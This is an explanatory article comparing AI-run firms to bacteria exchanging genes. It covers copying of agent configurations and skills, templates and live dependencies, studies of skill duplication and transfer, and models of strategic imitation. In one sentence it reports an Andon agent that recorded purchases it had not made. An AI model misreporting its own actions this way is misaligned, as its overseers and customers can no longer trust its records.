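# Horizontal transfer among AI-run firms: mergers, imitation and shared components

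## What it means for traits to pass between unrelated firms

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents do the management and most of the work, even if humans still own it, approve decisions or sign documents. An agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as write, for example by sending emails, placing orders or changing a website. Much of the knowledge that a conventional company's staff would hold in their memories and habits is instead stored in a configuration, the files and settings that determine how the agents behave. Anyone with access can copy these files in seconds, so an instruction that works well in one firm can be in use the same day in another, with different owners and no shared history.

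Biologists call the passing of traits between unrelated bacteria horizontal transfer, and they have studied for decades how it affects family trees and adaptation. Two of their questions also apply to firms. One is whether heavy borrowing between unrelated firms erases the lines of descent among them. The other is whether selection can still build complex adaptations when parts keep moving from one firm to another.

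### AI-run firms in late 2026

Few businesses meet the definition, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that built the agents. The closest example to an ordinary business under AI management comes from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up that buys small online companies and has a network of agents run them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the system was running three businesses, while a human owner set the direction and approved the most important decisions. One business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to assess. Skyfall supplied these figures, and there is no matching human-run business to compare with either of the first two.

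Andon Labs, also in San Francisco, runs real businesses largely to find out what goes wrong. Its founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for a boutique called Andon Market and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired two people to work in the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate reporter's account that by September 2026 the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

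Accounts differ on how much of the store Luna runs. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and turns to a human "Board" when it gets stuck. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. These accounts can both be true, since the agent deals with vendors and deliveries while people do the physical work. Andon Market is therefore a borderline case under the definition, because its management is AI but its labour is largely human.

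Polsia sells AI-run companies. A customer supplies an idea, and agents build the product, advertise it and answer support requests. *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $4.5 million with the founder, Ben Broca, as sole employee, but was openly sceptical of such revenue claims. By July 2026 Polsia had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million in the year, according to Exame's *Unipessoas milionárias* (2026). Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, told The Next New Thing, in *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, that about half of customers leave in the first month and that some of the revenue comes from one-off purchases such as domain names. These figures measure demand for Polsia's service and don't show whether the customers' companies earn anything. Exame adds that in companies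 without employees somebody still has to decide what to build, review the results and correct the errors.

Some anecdotes describe more ambitious firms. An investor told The Irish Times (*No employees and prototypes within days*, 2026) about a start-up that had a drug in animal testing but had not hired anyone.

Other evidence comes from simulations and staged trials. Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, which simulates a year of running a vending-machine business. According to the company's own account, translated into French in *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, every model struggled with it at the end of 2024, and Claude Opus 4 became the first to beat the human baseline in May 2025. A physical machine in Anthropic's office was making money by the end of 2025. Andon's San Francisco shop and Stockholm café, which had to pay rent and wages, both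 lost money at first. In late 2025, human players did several times better than the leading models at running a theme park in Skyfall's simulator. When an Andon agent took purchase requests from about 25 journalists in 2026, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that full automation was zero years away for vending machines, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. Nothing Andon has run so far tests the last two forecasts.

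### What a configuration carries

The simplest trait an AI-run firm could pass on is its instructions, the text that defines an agent's job, such as Luna's brief to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. A firm's configuration also includes its skills, tool connections and budgets. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, such as handling a refund.

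So does the organization chart, which sets the agents' roles and determines which of them settles disputes. A trait of this kind arose at one of Skyfall's businesses during a website update. A growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change. The system eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when agents disagree. Such a rule might take only a few lines to write, and another firm could adopt it without having had the problem.

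Memory, the notes and records that agents keep from earlier work, is harder to pass on than it looks, because a copied record helps another firm only if its agents look it up. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy that Luna itself had written.

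A firm with its own model could also pass on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets in a neural network and that determine how it responds. Andon Market cannot do this because Luna runs on Anthropic's model. Andon reports that its shop and café did better as new model versions came out, which suggests that firms using the same supplier's model can grow alike and improve together without passing anything to each other.

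Much of what a business needs cannot be copied like a file. Humans signed Andon Market's lease and helped with permits and other legal matters, with which Luna sometimes struggled, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs. Copying a permit does not give another shop the right to trade, and a good reputation belongs to the firm that customers have dealt with. A firm can transfer cash, and may be able to transfer contracts and credentials where the law and the other party allow, but it then no longer has them.

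### Descent and borrowing

In vertical transmission, a parent passes traits to its offspring. When a bacterium divides, for example, each daughter cell gets a copy of the chromosome. A chain of such steps from ancestor to descendant is called a lineage. Horizontal transfer passes traits between two organisms or firms when neither descends from the other.

Antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. Besides their chromosome, many bacteria carry small rings of DNA called plasmids. A cell with a resistance gene on a plasmid can connect to a neighbour, sometimes one of another species, and pass it a copy of the plasmid while keeping its own. The neighbour now survives a drug that would have killed it, but is otherwise unchanged. When it divides, its daughter cells inherit the plasmid. Any other genes on the plasmid spread with the resistance gene, even if they don't help the cell. Biologists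 call it hitchhiking when a trait spreads because it travels with a useful one.

Something similar happens in languages. English *father* and German *Vater* come from one word in a common ancestral language. English *yogurt* comes from Turkish, although English does not descend from Turkish. English speakers took the word and gave it an English plural, but did not adopt Turkish grammar.

Firms can acquire traits by descent or by horizontal transfer. The founders of a biotech start-up told The Irish Times that they recorded what they learned from building two automated labs, and that an agent now manages the construction of another on a budget of roughly $500,000. That knowledge passes down within one family. If a rival had obtained the same notes for a lab it already ran, the transfer would have been horizontal.

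Evolutionary economists compared a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, to genes long before AI agents existed. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends the analogy to organizations that use AI, and holds that institutional knowledge passes both down the generations and across organizations. The framework is theoretical and does not measure how much knowledge takes each route among AI-run firms. Harré also notes that, unlike genes, routines operate inside governance structures that people have designed. This means an owner can order or forbid a transfer.

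### Selection, once and repeatedly

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, the variants differ in fitness (how many offspring they leave), and fitness is heritable, so offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect it. None of these conditions requires genes, so firms can meet them too, provided one can say what counts as a firm's offspring.

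Breeders use a short equation that shows how the conditions work together:

R = h²S

Here S is the gap between the average of the individuals that reproduce and that of the whole population, h² is the share of that gap that their offspring keep, and R is the change in the population's average between generations. If AI-run shops earn $1,000 a month on average and founders copy only shops that earn $3,000, S is $2,000. If half of that advantage came from the shops' configurations and half from being on busy streets, h² is 0.5 and the copies earn $2,000 on average. If all of it came from the streets, the copies earn $1,000 on average, even if the founders copied the files exactly.

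All three conditions can hold and still produce little change. A better refund skill may spread to every firm and leave them otherwise as they were. Complex adaptations need cumulative selection, which takes many rounds, each building on what earlier rounds kept. Suppose a good configuration needs twenty settings, each with ten options, of which one is right. Trying complete configurations at random would take about 10²⁰ attempts. But if each right setting helps by itself, and firms keep the ones they have found, two hundred trials are enough.

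That second figure depends on reliable retention. If each round of copying preserves a trait with probability 0.9, only about 35% of lines still have it after ten rounds. With probability 0.999, 99% do. The figure also depends on each setting helping by itself, and many do not. A trait's value often depends on the firm's other traits, which geneticists call epistasis. For example, Skyfall's coordinating agent is useful where agents can pass a task back and forth, but it would have no disputes to settle in a firm with a single agent.

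Horizontal transfer causes recombination, the mixing of traits from different sources in one organism or firm. Recombination can help a firm by combining improvements that arose separately, so the firm doesn't have to find them all itself. It can also hurt a firm by overwriting one of a set of traits that worked well together. The effect depends largely on the transfer rate, which is how often, per round of selection, a firm replaces or adds a trait by taking it from an unrelated firm. A firm that borrows one trait in ten rounds has a rate of 0.1.

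### Copying a part and copying a whole

The owner of an online shop might come across an unrelated, well-run shop whose configuration is public and copy only its skill for handling refunds. Her shop keeps its own instructions, memory and suppliers but gains one new trait, much as a bacterium does when it picks up a plasmid.

Now suppose that she has no shop. She copies the entire configuration, registers a company, opens a bank account and starts the agents. Nearly everything the new firm does on its first day comes from a single source, in the same combination. This resembles reproduction, even if the original firm's owner has never heard of her. A rose grown from a neighbour's cutting is likewise the offspring of the neighbour's rose, even though it grows in someone else's garden.

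Ownership is therefore a poor guide to descent. A subsidiary whose configuration was written from scratch inherits little from its parent company, while a copy made by a stranger may inherit nearly everything from the original firm. Copying a whole firm also keeps interdependent traits together, so selection can spread a successful combination intact. When firms borrow single parts, selection can spread one part through many firms that have little else in common, and the part's success may be weak evidence about the firm it came from.

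A template is a published configuration for an agent, a team or a whole company that others can import, and it allows either kind of copying. Paperclip's *Businesses run by agents, governed by humans* presents an open-source platform that arranges agents into companies with organization charts and budgets. On a platform like this, whether importing a template counts as descent depends on whether the user is starting a new firm or adding a piece to a working one.

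Some cases fall between inheritance and horizontal transfer. A founder may copy four-fifths of a configuration and write the rest. An existing company may replace its entire configuration with another firm's while keeping its name, customers and cash. It is still the same company in law, but its configuration descends from the other firm, so anyone drawing a family tree has to decide whether to trace legal identity or configuration. A firm that began as a whole copy can also borrow parts from unrelated firms later, just as bacteria reproduce by dividing but also pick up plasmids.

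### The claim that AI firms copy exactly

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is the boldest statement of what copying could do for firms. It describes a future company where AIs can do basically anything a human can and fill every job, including management. Patel is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes such firms.

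A company today has to find and train each engineer, but Patel argues that a company of AIs could train one and copy it, with its skills, judgment and unspoken know-how intact. It could also copy a whole team, and so replicate whichever group of complementary skills has worked best. What the copies learn would flow back to a central model through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. Patel concludes that such firms will evolve in a way human companies cannot, drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that they "cannot replicate themselves" because they consist of people, who are not easily copied.

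In Lewontin's terms, Patel expects AI to supply the heredity that human firms lack. Selection also requires variation, so it could not act on a thousand identical firms. Patel expects variation to come from lucky mistakes, deliberate experiments and new inventions, which should be more frequent with millions of AIs at work.

Present-day trials give more support to the claim that files copy exactly than to the claim that behaviour does. SFist reported that Luna struggled to reproduce its own logo, a basic smiley face, from one use to the next. If one agent varies that much between tasks, two firms with identical files may also behave differently, and selection acts on what firms do. Luna's inconsistency shows that the claim about behaviour needs separate evidence, though it doesn't refute an essay about much more capable systems.

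Most of the copying that Patel describes also takes place under one owner. Patel asks why other firms would exist, and answers that a giant company still needs profits and losses from an outside market to correct its plans. Patel expects less to pass between competitors, because once labour is trivial to copy, a firm's advantage lies in its proprietary models and data, which owners will guard. In Patel's example, General Motors can hire as many Tesla engineers as it wants, but it cannot get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving used to train it, without stealing them.

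## Shared templates and components

Patel expects firms to guard their best models and data from rivals, but much know-how is public. People publish skills, agents and whole company configurations that any firm can download and use without dealing with whoever wrote them. This channel of horizontal transfer is the easiest to study because it leaves files behind. However, most of the files researchers have counted come from public software projects, and no count separates out AI-run firms.

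### Exporting and importing a company

The open-source platform Paperclip can export a company as a folder of readable text files. According to Paperclip's *Export & Import*, one file holds the company's name, description and goal. Each agent has a file with its role, instructions and place in the reporting structure, and other files define projects and skills. A settings file records budgets, the kind of program each agent runs on and the names of any passwords or access keys the agents need.

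The export never includes the passwords and keys themselves. If one of the agents takes payments, whoever imports the company has to supply a payment key before that agent can work. The export also omits file paths specific to the original machine and the ID numbers from Paperclip's database. The listed contents don't include the agents' accumulated memories either, so a lesson they learned from experience is passed on only if someone has written it into an instruction or a skill.

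According to Paperclip's *Company Commands*, the default export includes only the company file and the agents. A user who wants a full clone has to ask for projects, tasks and skills as well. An import takes everything in the package unless the user limits the selection.

To import, the user points Paperclip at a folder, a zip file or a repository on GitHub, a website where developers share software. A repository is one project's files and the history of changes to them. The user then sets one option in the command to either create a new company, which is close to reproduction, or add to an existing one, which is horizontal transfer.

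Before an import changes anything, Paperclip's server shows the user what it would create, update or skip, along with any warnings, and the user can then cancel or continue. Imported agents start with their schedules (which Paperclip calls heartbeats) switched off. The owner is supposed to check each agent's settings, set a budget and supply the missing keys before turning the schedule on. Unlike a bacterium, which can use the genes on a new plasmid straight away, an imported agent does no scheduled work until somebody activates it.

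### Merging a team into a running company

Suppose an online shop has three agents, named ceo, cto and support, and its owner wants to import a published engineering team whose agents are named ceo, cto and engineer. Two of the names clash, and Paperclip has three rules for handling clashes. Rename, the default, adds a suffix to the imported agent's name. Skip keeps the existing agent and drops the imported one. Replace overwrites the existing agent.

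| Rule | Agents after the merge | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | ceo, cto, support, ceo-2, cto-2, engineer | Three new agents, with two agents in each of the top jobs |
| Skip | ceo, cto, support, engineer | One new agent; the shop's own ceo and cto stay as they were |
| Replace | imported ceo, imported cto, support, engineer | One new agent; the shop loses its own ceo and cto configurations |

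Any of these results may need repair. After a rename, the owner has to decide which chief executive is in charge and which technology chief the engineer reports to. After a skip, the engineer arrives without the technology chief it was designed to work under, and its instructions may rely on code reviews that the shop's own cto never does. After a replacement, the support agent answers to a chief executive whose instructions came from a company that may have had no customers. All three problems come from interdependence between agents. Paperclip's guide advises backing up before using replace.

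The rules compare only names. If the shop had called its technology chief "tech-lead", the imported cto would not have caused a clash, and the shop would have ended up with two technology chiefs whichever rule the owner chose. A careful owner could avoid most of this by importing only the engineer, since Paperclip lets users pick agents one by one.

Bacteria also take in traits in more than one way. A plasmid adds genes alongside the cell's own, much as the rename rule does. A bacterium can also swap a stretch of its chromosome for a matching stretch of foreign DNA, which is closer to the replace rule. In the example, one import adds three agents, adds one, or adds one and replaces two, depending on the rule the owner chose. Anyone estimating a transfer rate from a log of imports would therefore need to know each owner's rule.

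### Copies, pinned versions and live dependencies

After the merge, the shop has its own copy of what it took, which can diverge from the original. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, give the example of a published spreadsheet skill. Someone copied the whole 10,600-character workflow and added about 2,700 characters, including an instruction to read another skill first. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) sorts 1,126 cases of such tailoring into 46 patterns.

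A firm can also depend on a live upstream component ("upstream" is the programmers' word for the source that others build on). Its agents then load whatever version the publisher currently offers. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same refund skill, which lets an agent refund up to $50 without approval, and the publisher changes the limit to $500. Shops with their own copies keep the $50 limit until someone installs the new version. Shops with a live dependency switch to the $500 limit the next time their agents load the skill, without anyone at those shops taking any action.

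A live dependency has no close counterpart in bacteria. Once a plasmid has entered a cell, later mutations in the donor's plasmid do not change the recipient's copy. With a live dependency, any correction or mistake reaches every dependent firm at once. Variation also disappears, because while all 1,000 shops load the same file, competition among them cannot favour one refund skill over another, although their owners may still press the publisher to improve it. A hosted model is also a live dependency, on a larger scale.

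Pinning is a compromise between the two, in which the firm refers to the upstream file but names one fixed version of it. Git, the system GitHub uses to track changes, makes this practical because it stores each recorded change as a commit, with an identifier computed from the contents. Nobody can alter an old version without also changing its identifier. The draft *Agent Companies Specification*, written with Paperclip in mind but intended for any similar platform, has a strict mode in which every reference to a file on GitHub must name a commit. It also recommends recording a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. An importing program should check the hash and refuse the file if it doesn't match. A looser development mode lets a reference follow the newest version, with a warning.

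A firm that pins a skill gets a new version only when someone moves the pin. It still relies on the publisher to keep the file available, unless it stores a copy. Under the specification, a package can contain a file ("vendored"), point to it ("referenced") or point to it while keeping a local copy ("mirrored"). By default, packages point to other people's work unless the right to redistribute it is clear. Paperclip also exports pointers to upstream skills by default, so some of an exported company's skills may have to be fetched separately.

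If firms kept the same records, investigators could also use them to trace who had taken which configurations from where. Under the specification, a skill's source record can include the original repository, the commit, the author to credit and the licence, and compliant tools must preserve licence and attribution data through export and import. At present, most investigators would have to guess where a configuration came from because, as Zhu and colleagues note, published skills usually carry no version history or statement of origin.

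### Formats for companies and for parts

Agent Companies packages can describe a company, a team, an agent, a project or a task in plain text, and they use the existing file format for skills. They need no central registry, so any GitHub repository can serve as a package. A team package is a branch of an organization chart, and an importer can attach it under an existing manager. The owner in the example could have used that option to place the engineering team below the shop's own ceo.

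Agent Plugins 1.0, a rival format that appeared in August 2026, has larger backers but packages less. Representatives from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it, and Kirschner (2026) describes it on behalf of its steering committee in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. A plugin is a folder that can hold skills, settings for tool connections, or both. These connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to databases, browsers and other live systems. Five products could load such plugins at the time, including OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code.

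The Agent Plugins format leaves out agents because products still define them differently, so a plugin carries no organization chart. The format also leaves updates, proof of origin and trust to each product. Firms can therefore use plugins to share a capability, such as a procedure for releasing software and access to the release system, while the recipient keeps its own structure. If this format becomes standard, firms will find it easier to borrow parts from one another than to copy a whole firm.

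Plugins can also combine copied files with live dependencies. The skill in a plugin is a file that the firm now owns. But if the tool connection leads to a server run by someone else, the plugin contains only the settings for reaching that server. The operator can change what the server does at any time, even if the firm has pinned the plugin to a fixed version.

### How public skills change

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed skills on GitHub from September 2025 to April 2026, but they did not try to measure how often skills pass from one project to another, which is hard to do. They began with 196,970 repositories that had more than three stars (users' bookmarks) and more than three commits (saved sets of changes). In these they found 296,051 candidate skill files with a name, a description and more than 100 bytes of text. They then kept only skills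 with more than three commits, excluded commits that only fixed typos or blank space, and removed duplicates. This left 84,200 skills in 7,776 repositories, with 750,898 commits.

Even these skills changed little. After their creation, 58.5% had fewer than five changes, and 4% had more than twenty. Of the changes, 83.1% came within a week of the previous one. Developers seem to adjust a skill soon after writing it and then leave it alone. The filter had already removed the skills that change least, so public skills as a whole must change even less. Before filtering, only 64.3% had at least two substantive commits.

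The changes were also small. Among 5,628 heavily edited skills, reorganizing the structure accounted for 2.44% of changes, and most of the rest added or refined instructions. Cumulative selection could proceed through small edits like these, but the study does not show that the edited skills worked better.

The design cannot reveal copying because it follows each file only inside its own repository. If a developer copies a skill from another project, its history starts over, so the copy looks like a new invention. If the developer later pastes in an improvement from elsewhere, the change looks like a local edit. Removing duplicates may also have discarded identical copies, the clearest sign of borrowing.

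### How many skills are copies

Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, looked for duplicates among 40,285 skills listed on the marketplace skills.sh in early February 2026. After converting the names to lower case and removing special characters, they found that 46.3% of the listings shared a name with at least one other. Shared names are weak evidence of copying, since two people can independently write a skill called "code-review". Comparing names also misses copies that have been renamed. *SkillCenter* (2026) records a skill that appeared on another marketplace under two different names with identical text.

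Comparing the files themselves gives firmer results. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) gathered 3.8 million skill files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026 and found that 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. Long files are very unlikely to match exactly by chance, so most of these copies must share an origin. A match does not show which copy came first, or whether both came from a third source.

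Exact matching misses any copy that someone has edited. Zhu and colleagues trained a program to recognize related skills from their descriptions, instructions and code, and ran it on 137,470 skills from a marketplace. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill, and 95.3% of the resembling pairs had different authors. The share of exact duplicates is probably lower than in *GitSkills* because that collection counts a popular skill once for every project that holds it. The researchers acknowledge that two authors can write similar text independently, so resemblance does not prove copying. A less strict setting of the program also raised the 66.8% figure to 89.0%.

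Inferring descent from resemblance requires dates. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the history of every valid skill file in *GitSkills* to date 2.19 million adoptions, each the first time a repository acquired a particular skill. If a single commit added ten or more skill files and one earlier repository already held at least half of those skills, Seddik treated the commit as a copy from that repository. One skill, a set of guidelines for web design, reached 972 repositories through chains of up to twelve copies.

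Almost all the copies came from a few repositories, and most adoptions led to no further adoptions. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the top 10% of skills in the public registry for the agent program OpenClaw received 46.93% of downloads. Projects took whole catalogues or large bundles far more often than single skills. This favours hitchhiking, because someone who wants one skill from a catalogue of fifty may install the other forty-nine with it.

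Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of the original. If the 1,000 shops in the refund example had copies and behaved like these projects, about 209 of them would adopt the publisher's new limit. Copies under one owner were more likely to change together, with odds 3.32 times higher than under several owners. Seddik cites a finding from *From Registry to Repository* (2026) that developers never modified 53% of the registry skills they reused. In practice, public skills therefore behave much more like plasmids than like live dependencies, and lines of copies can grow apart.

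The network is better at showing how skills were distributed than who wrote them. Seddik checked it against 1,534 folders in which an installation program had recorded the true source. The reconstructed date was within a week of the record in 94.6% of cases, but the method named the true source in only 26.7%, so a family tree built this way would have many wrong parents. The method tends to credit a large catalogue that had the skill early, even where the developer took it from a smaller one.

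### Whether borrowed skills work elsewhere

Copying a file exactly does not guarantee that the recipient will use it. As Destefanis and colleagues explain, the model reads a skill's short description, compares it with the task and decides whether to load the rest. If the description is vague, the agent may ignore the skill without showing an error message. Huang and colleagues found that 28.9% of the skills in their collection did not specify when to use them. Other skills refer to things the recipient lacks. In Seddik's data, skills copied into folders for other agent programs often named tools that only Anthropic's Claude Code provides.

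Experiments on moving skills between models have produced large gains. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write skills for 85 professional tasks. A second session of the same model wrote tests for each skill's output, and the first session revised the skill until it passed. A hidden test then returned only success or failure, for up to five rounds. Opus solved 71.1% of the tasks with the finished skills, compared with 30.6% without skills and 53.5% with human-written ones.

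The researchers then gave the same skills to six other models, whose success rates rose by 35.4 to 44.1 percentage points, so the skills are not tied to the model that wrote them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 29.6% to 65.0%, though it did slightly better, at 69.8%, with skills it had developed itself. But the six models faced the same tasks for which Opus had developed the skills, and results on the hidden test had already helped determine which versions were kept. The experiment is like giving a firm's manual to new staff doing the same jobs. It doesn't show how well the manual would work at another firm with different jobs.

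In *VeriSkill*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) improved a skill for program verification on one set of tasks and tested it on another. Program verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. When an agent failed, their system determined whether the skill had caused the failure, grouped similar failures and drafted a general lesson. It accepted a revision only if the pass rate rose on a separate set of problems. This is cumulative selection on a single skill. When the researchers removed the loop that tests and revises each lesson on similar problems, the pass rate with one verification tool, Dafny, fell from 57.3% to 36.0%.

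Five other models used the final skill developed with OpenAI's Codex, unchanged, in a different agent program. Each scored 15.3 to 43.7 points higher on the Dafny test problems than it had without a skill. The weakest models still had low pass rates, because a good procedure does not help much if the model cannot carry it out. The problems were new but of the same kind, so the result supports transfer between firms that do the same technical work with different models.

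Skills that people had published did much worse in the same study. The researchers took expert skills from GitHub, and a specialist with seven years' experience checked them. On Dafny, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 14.0% of the problems with no skill and 7.7% with the published one. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 17.0% to 12.3%. On another tool, Frama-C, the published skills helped by a percentage point or two. An expert's approval was a poor guide to whether a skill would help an agent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that SWE-Skills-Bench, an earlier benchmark on software projects, found limited gains from skills, and some losses where a skill conflicted with the project around it.

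*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing borrowing between businesses. It used 24 simulated business settings, each with five training tasks, five test tasks and rules that a model could not know in advance, such as one company's date for treating invoices as expired. The training tasks revealed the rules piecemeal, and the test tasks combined them in new ways. An agent wrote what it had learned into a skill, and a fresh agent used that skill on the test tasks. Within the same setting, these skills raised average scores by up to 16.44 points.

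To see whether the skills worked elsewhere, the researchers chose one setting each from customer management, finance and enterprise resource planning (ERP), which covers a company's internal operations, and tested each skill in all three. When the agent had learned from the correct answers, five of the six transfers to another domain produced lower scores than using no skill. The worst, from finance to ERP, lowered the score by 5.0 points. When the agent had seen only the scores of its own attempts, three of the six transfers helped. The ERP skill raised the finance score by 6.5 points, and the worst transfer lowered the score by 1.0 point.

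Zhou and colleagues compare the first result to overfitting, in which a learner fits its examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. An agent that sees the correct answers can write down the source company's own rules, which may be wrong elsewhere, while one that sees only scores seems to record more general ways of working. The differences are small for a test with five tasks per setting, each run three times, so the pattern across the transfers deserves more weight than any single number. The test is also harsher than most real borrowing, because a finance firm would more naturally take a skill from another finance firm.

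General methods may transfer to more settings than business rules do. In *FREEEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) describe a skill that guides an agent in improving other agents, including what to test, how much evidence to collect, which changes to keep and when to stop. They developed one version on a benchmark of customer conversations and then used it, unchanged, to improve agents for abstract puzzles. The average score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, was 64.3%, compared with 55.4% for the unimproved agent. On interactive puzzle games, scored by efficiency relative to humans, the average was 71.0%, compared with 61.0%. In both cases the borrowed skill did at least as well as one developed on the puzzles themselves. A firm that borrows such a skill still has to run its own tests, so it keeps changes that worked in its own setting.

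## Copying rivals from the outside

A firm can learn from a rival without access to its files. A shop's owner can read a successful rival's website, place an order, complain to its support agent and then try to build something similar. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (Posen, Ross and colleagues, 2022) defines strategic imitation as a purposeful attempt to reproduce all or part of what other firms make, do or decide, in pursuit of competitive advantage. This is horizontal transfer, but the imitator has to rebuild the practice from what it can see. Hoverflies, which have no sting, are a rough parallel in biology because they evolved the stripes of wasps without taking any wasp genes.

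Most research on imitation uses computer models of human firms. No studies seem to have examined AI-run firms imitating one another, so the evidence on AI comes from related cases, such as developers who train models on the answers of a competitor's model and agents that rewrite news stories.

### From a rival's results to a working copy

Suppose an AI-run shop is losing customers to a rival. Its agents notice that the rival has better reviews, guess that generous refunds explain them, write their own refund skill, and after a month decide whether to keep it. They can go wrong at each step.

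Agents that copy a rival's refund policy can see its reviews but not its profits, and the refunds may be losing it money. The rival may also have been lucky. Among 1,000 shops with identical prospects, a few will have an excellent year by chance, and those are the ones that others notice.

Guessing the cause is harder. The good reviews might come from fast delivery instead of refunds, and the rival's own agents may not know which. Management researchers call this problem causal ambiguity. Successful firms can even be known for practices that don't improve their performance. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) cites a 2000 study by Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein, who found that companies associated with popular management techniques did not perform better than others, but were more admired and paid their chief executives more.

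Next the agents have to rebuild a practice they have seen only from outside. They can observe that the rival refunds a $30 order at once, but not whether its limit is $50 or $100, or whether it refuses customers who claim too often. Agents have an advantage over human imitators because they can easily put hundreds of test questions to the rival's support agent, though they learn only about the cases they ask about.

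The last step is a test, which is weak if the shop only compares sales before and after the change. Suppose the new policy raises monthly sales by 2%, but sales normally vary by about 10% from month to month. The shop would need roughly 200 months of data on each side of the change to tell the effect from chance. It could learn much faster by offering the new policy to a random half of its customers.

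### Why small errors can spoil a copy

Even an imitator that makes few mistakes may achieve little of its rival's success. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, asked whether complexity alone could protect a successful firm, so his model left out the usual barriers to imitation, such as scarce resources or strategic moves by the leader. It is an NK model, a type that Stuart Kauffman developed in evolutionary biology.

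In an NK model, a firm makes N choices, each with two options. Each choice contributes something to the firm's performance, and the size of the contribution depends on that choice and on K others. Performance is the average of the contributions:

P = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The modeller draws the possible values of each contribution at random between 0 and 1. K measures how interdependent the choices are. Each choice can be judged by itself when K is 0, while changing any choice alters the contribution of every other choice when K is N − 1.

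Two choices are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a shop can give instant refunds, run an automatic fraud check, do both or do neither, with these results:

| Instant refunds | Fraud check | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

A shop that does neither can't improve by changing one thing at a time, because either change alone makes it worse off. Researchers call this position a local peak. If the shop copies only the instant refunds from a better-performing rival that does both, its performance falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though it copied them correctly.

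Suppose a leader has made ten choices, all of them right, and an imitator copies each correctly with probability 0.9. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The effect of errors depends on K. If K is 0 and every choice is worth the same, the imitator gets nine choices right on average and a firm choosing at random gets five, so the imitator keeps four-fifths of the leader's advantage over a random firm. If K is 9, a single error changes all ten contributions to new random values, so an imperfect copy does no better on average than a firm choosing at random. The imitator then keeps about 35% of the leader's advantage on average.

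A firm can repair some copying errors by trying to reverse each choice in turn. This will find the error in the roughly 39% of copies that have exactly one. About 26% have two or more, and correcting one may not improve anything until the firm has corrected the others too. If firms copied each choice with 99% accuracy, 90% of copies would be perfect, but that would fall to 37% for a strategy with 100 choices. An AI firm's configuration could easily contain 100 instructions that matter.

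Rivkin found that firms improving one step at a time soon get stuck with mediocre strategies that no small change can improve, and that when firms try to copy a high performer's entire strategy, small errors greatly reduce their performance. Firms also can't calculate the best strategy. A set of 100 two-way choices has about 10³⁰ combinations, and Rivkin showed that the search is intractable in the sense of NP-completeness, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of choices grows. This may be why some strategies remain unmatched even though anyone can study them, and why others stay profitable after competitors have adopted many of their elements.

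A sequel, *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), compares a firm that replicates its own strategy in a new place with rivals that imitate it. Simple strategies are as easy to imitate as to replicate, and very intricate ones are hard to imitate or replicate. The original firm has an advantage when the strategy is moderately complex, provided it knows more than its rivals about why the strategy worked. AI-run firms may keep that advantage even with very intricate strategies, because a firm that duplicates its own files makes no copying errors, while a rival working from outside still does. The duplicate could still fail if the new market differs from the old one.

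### How much to copy

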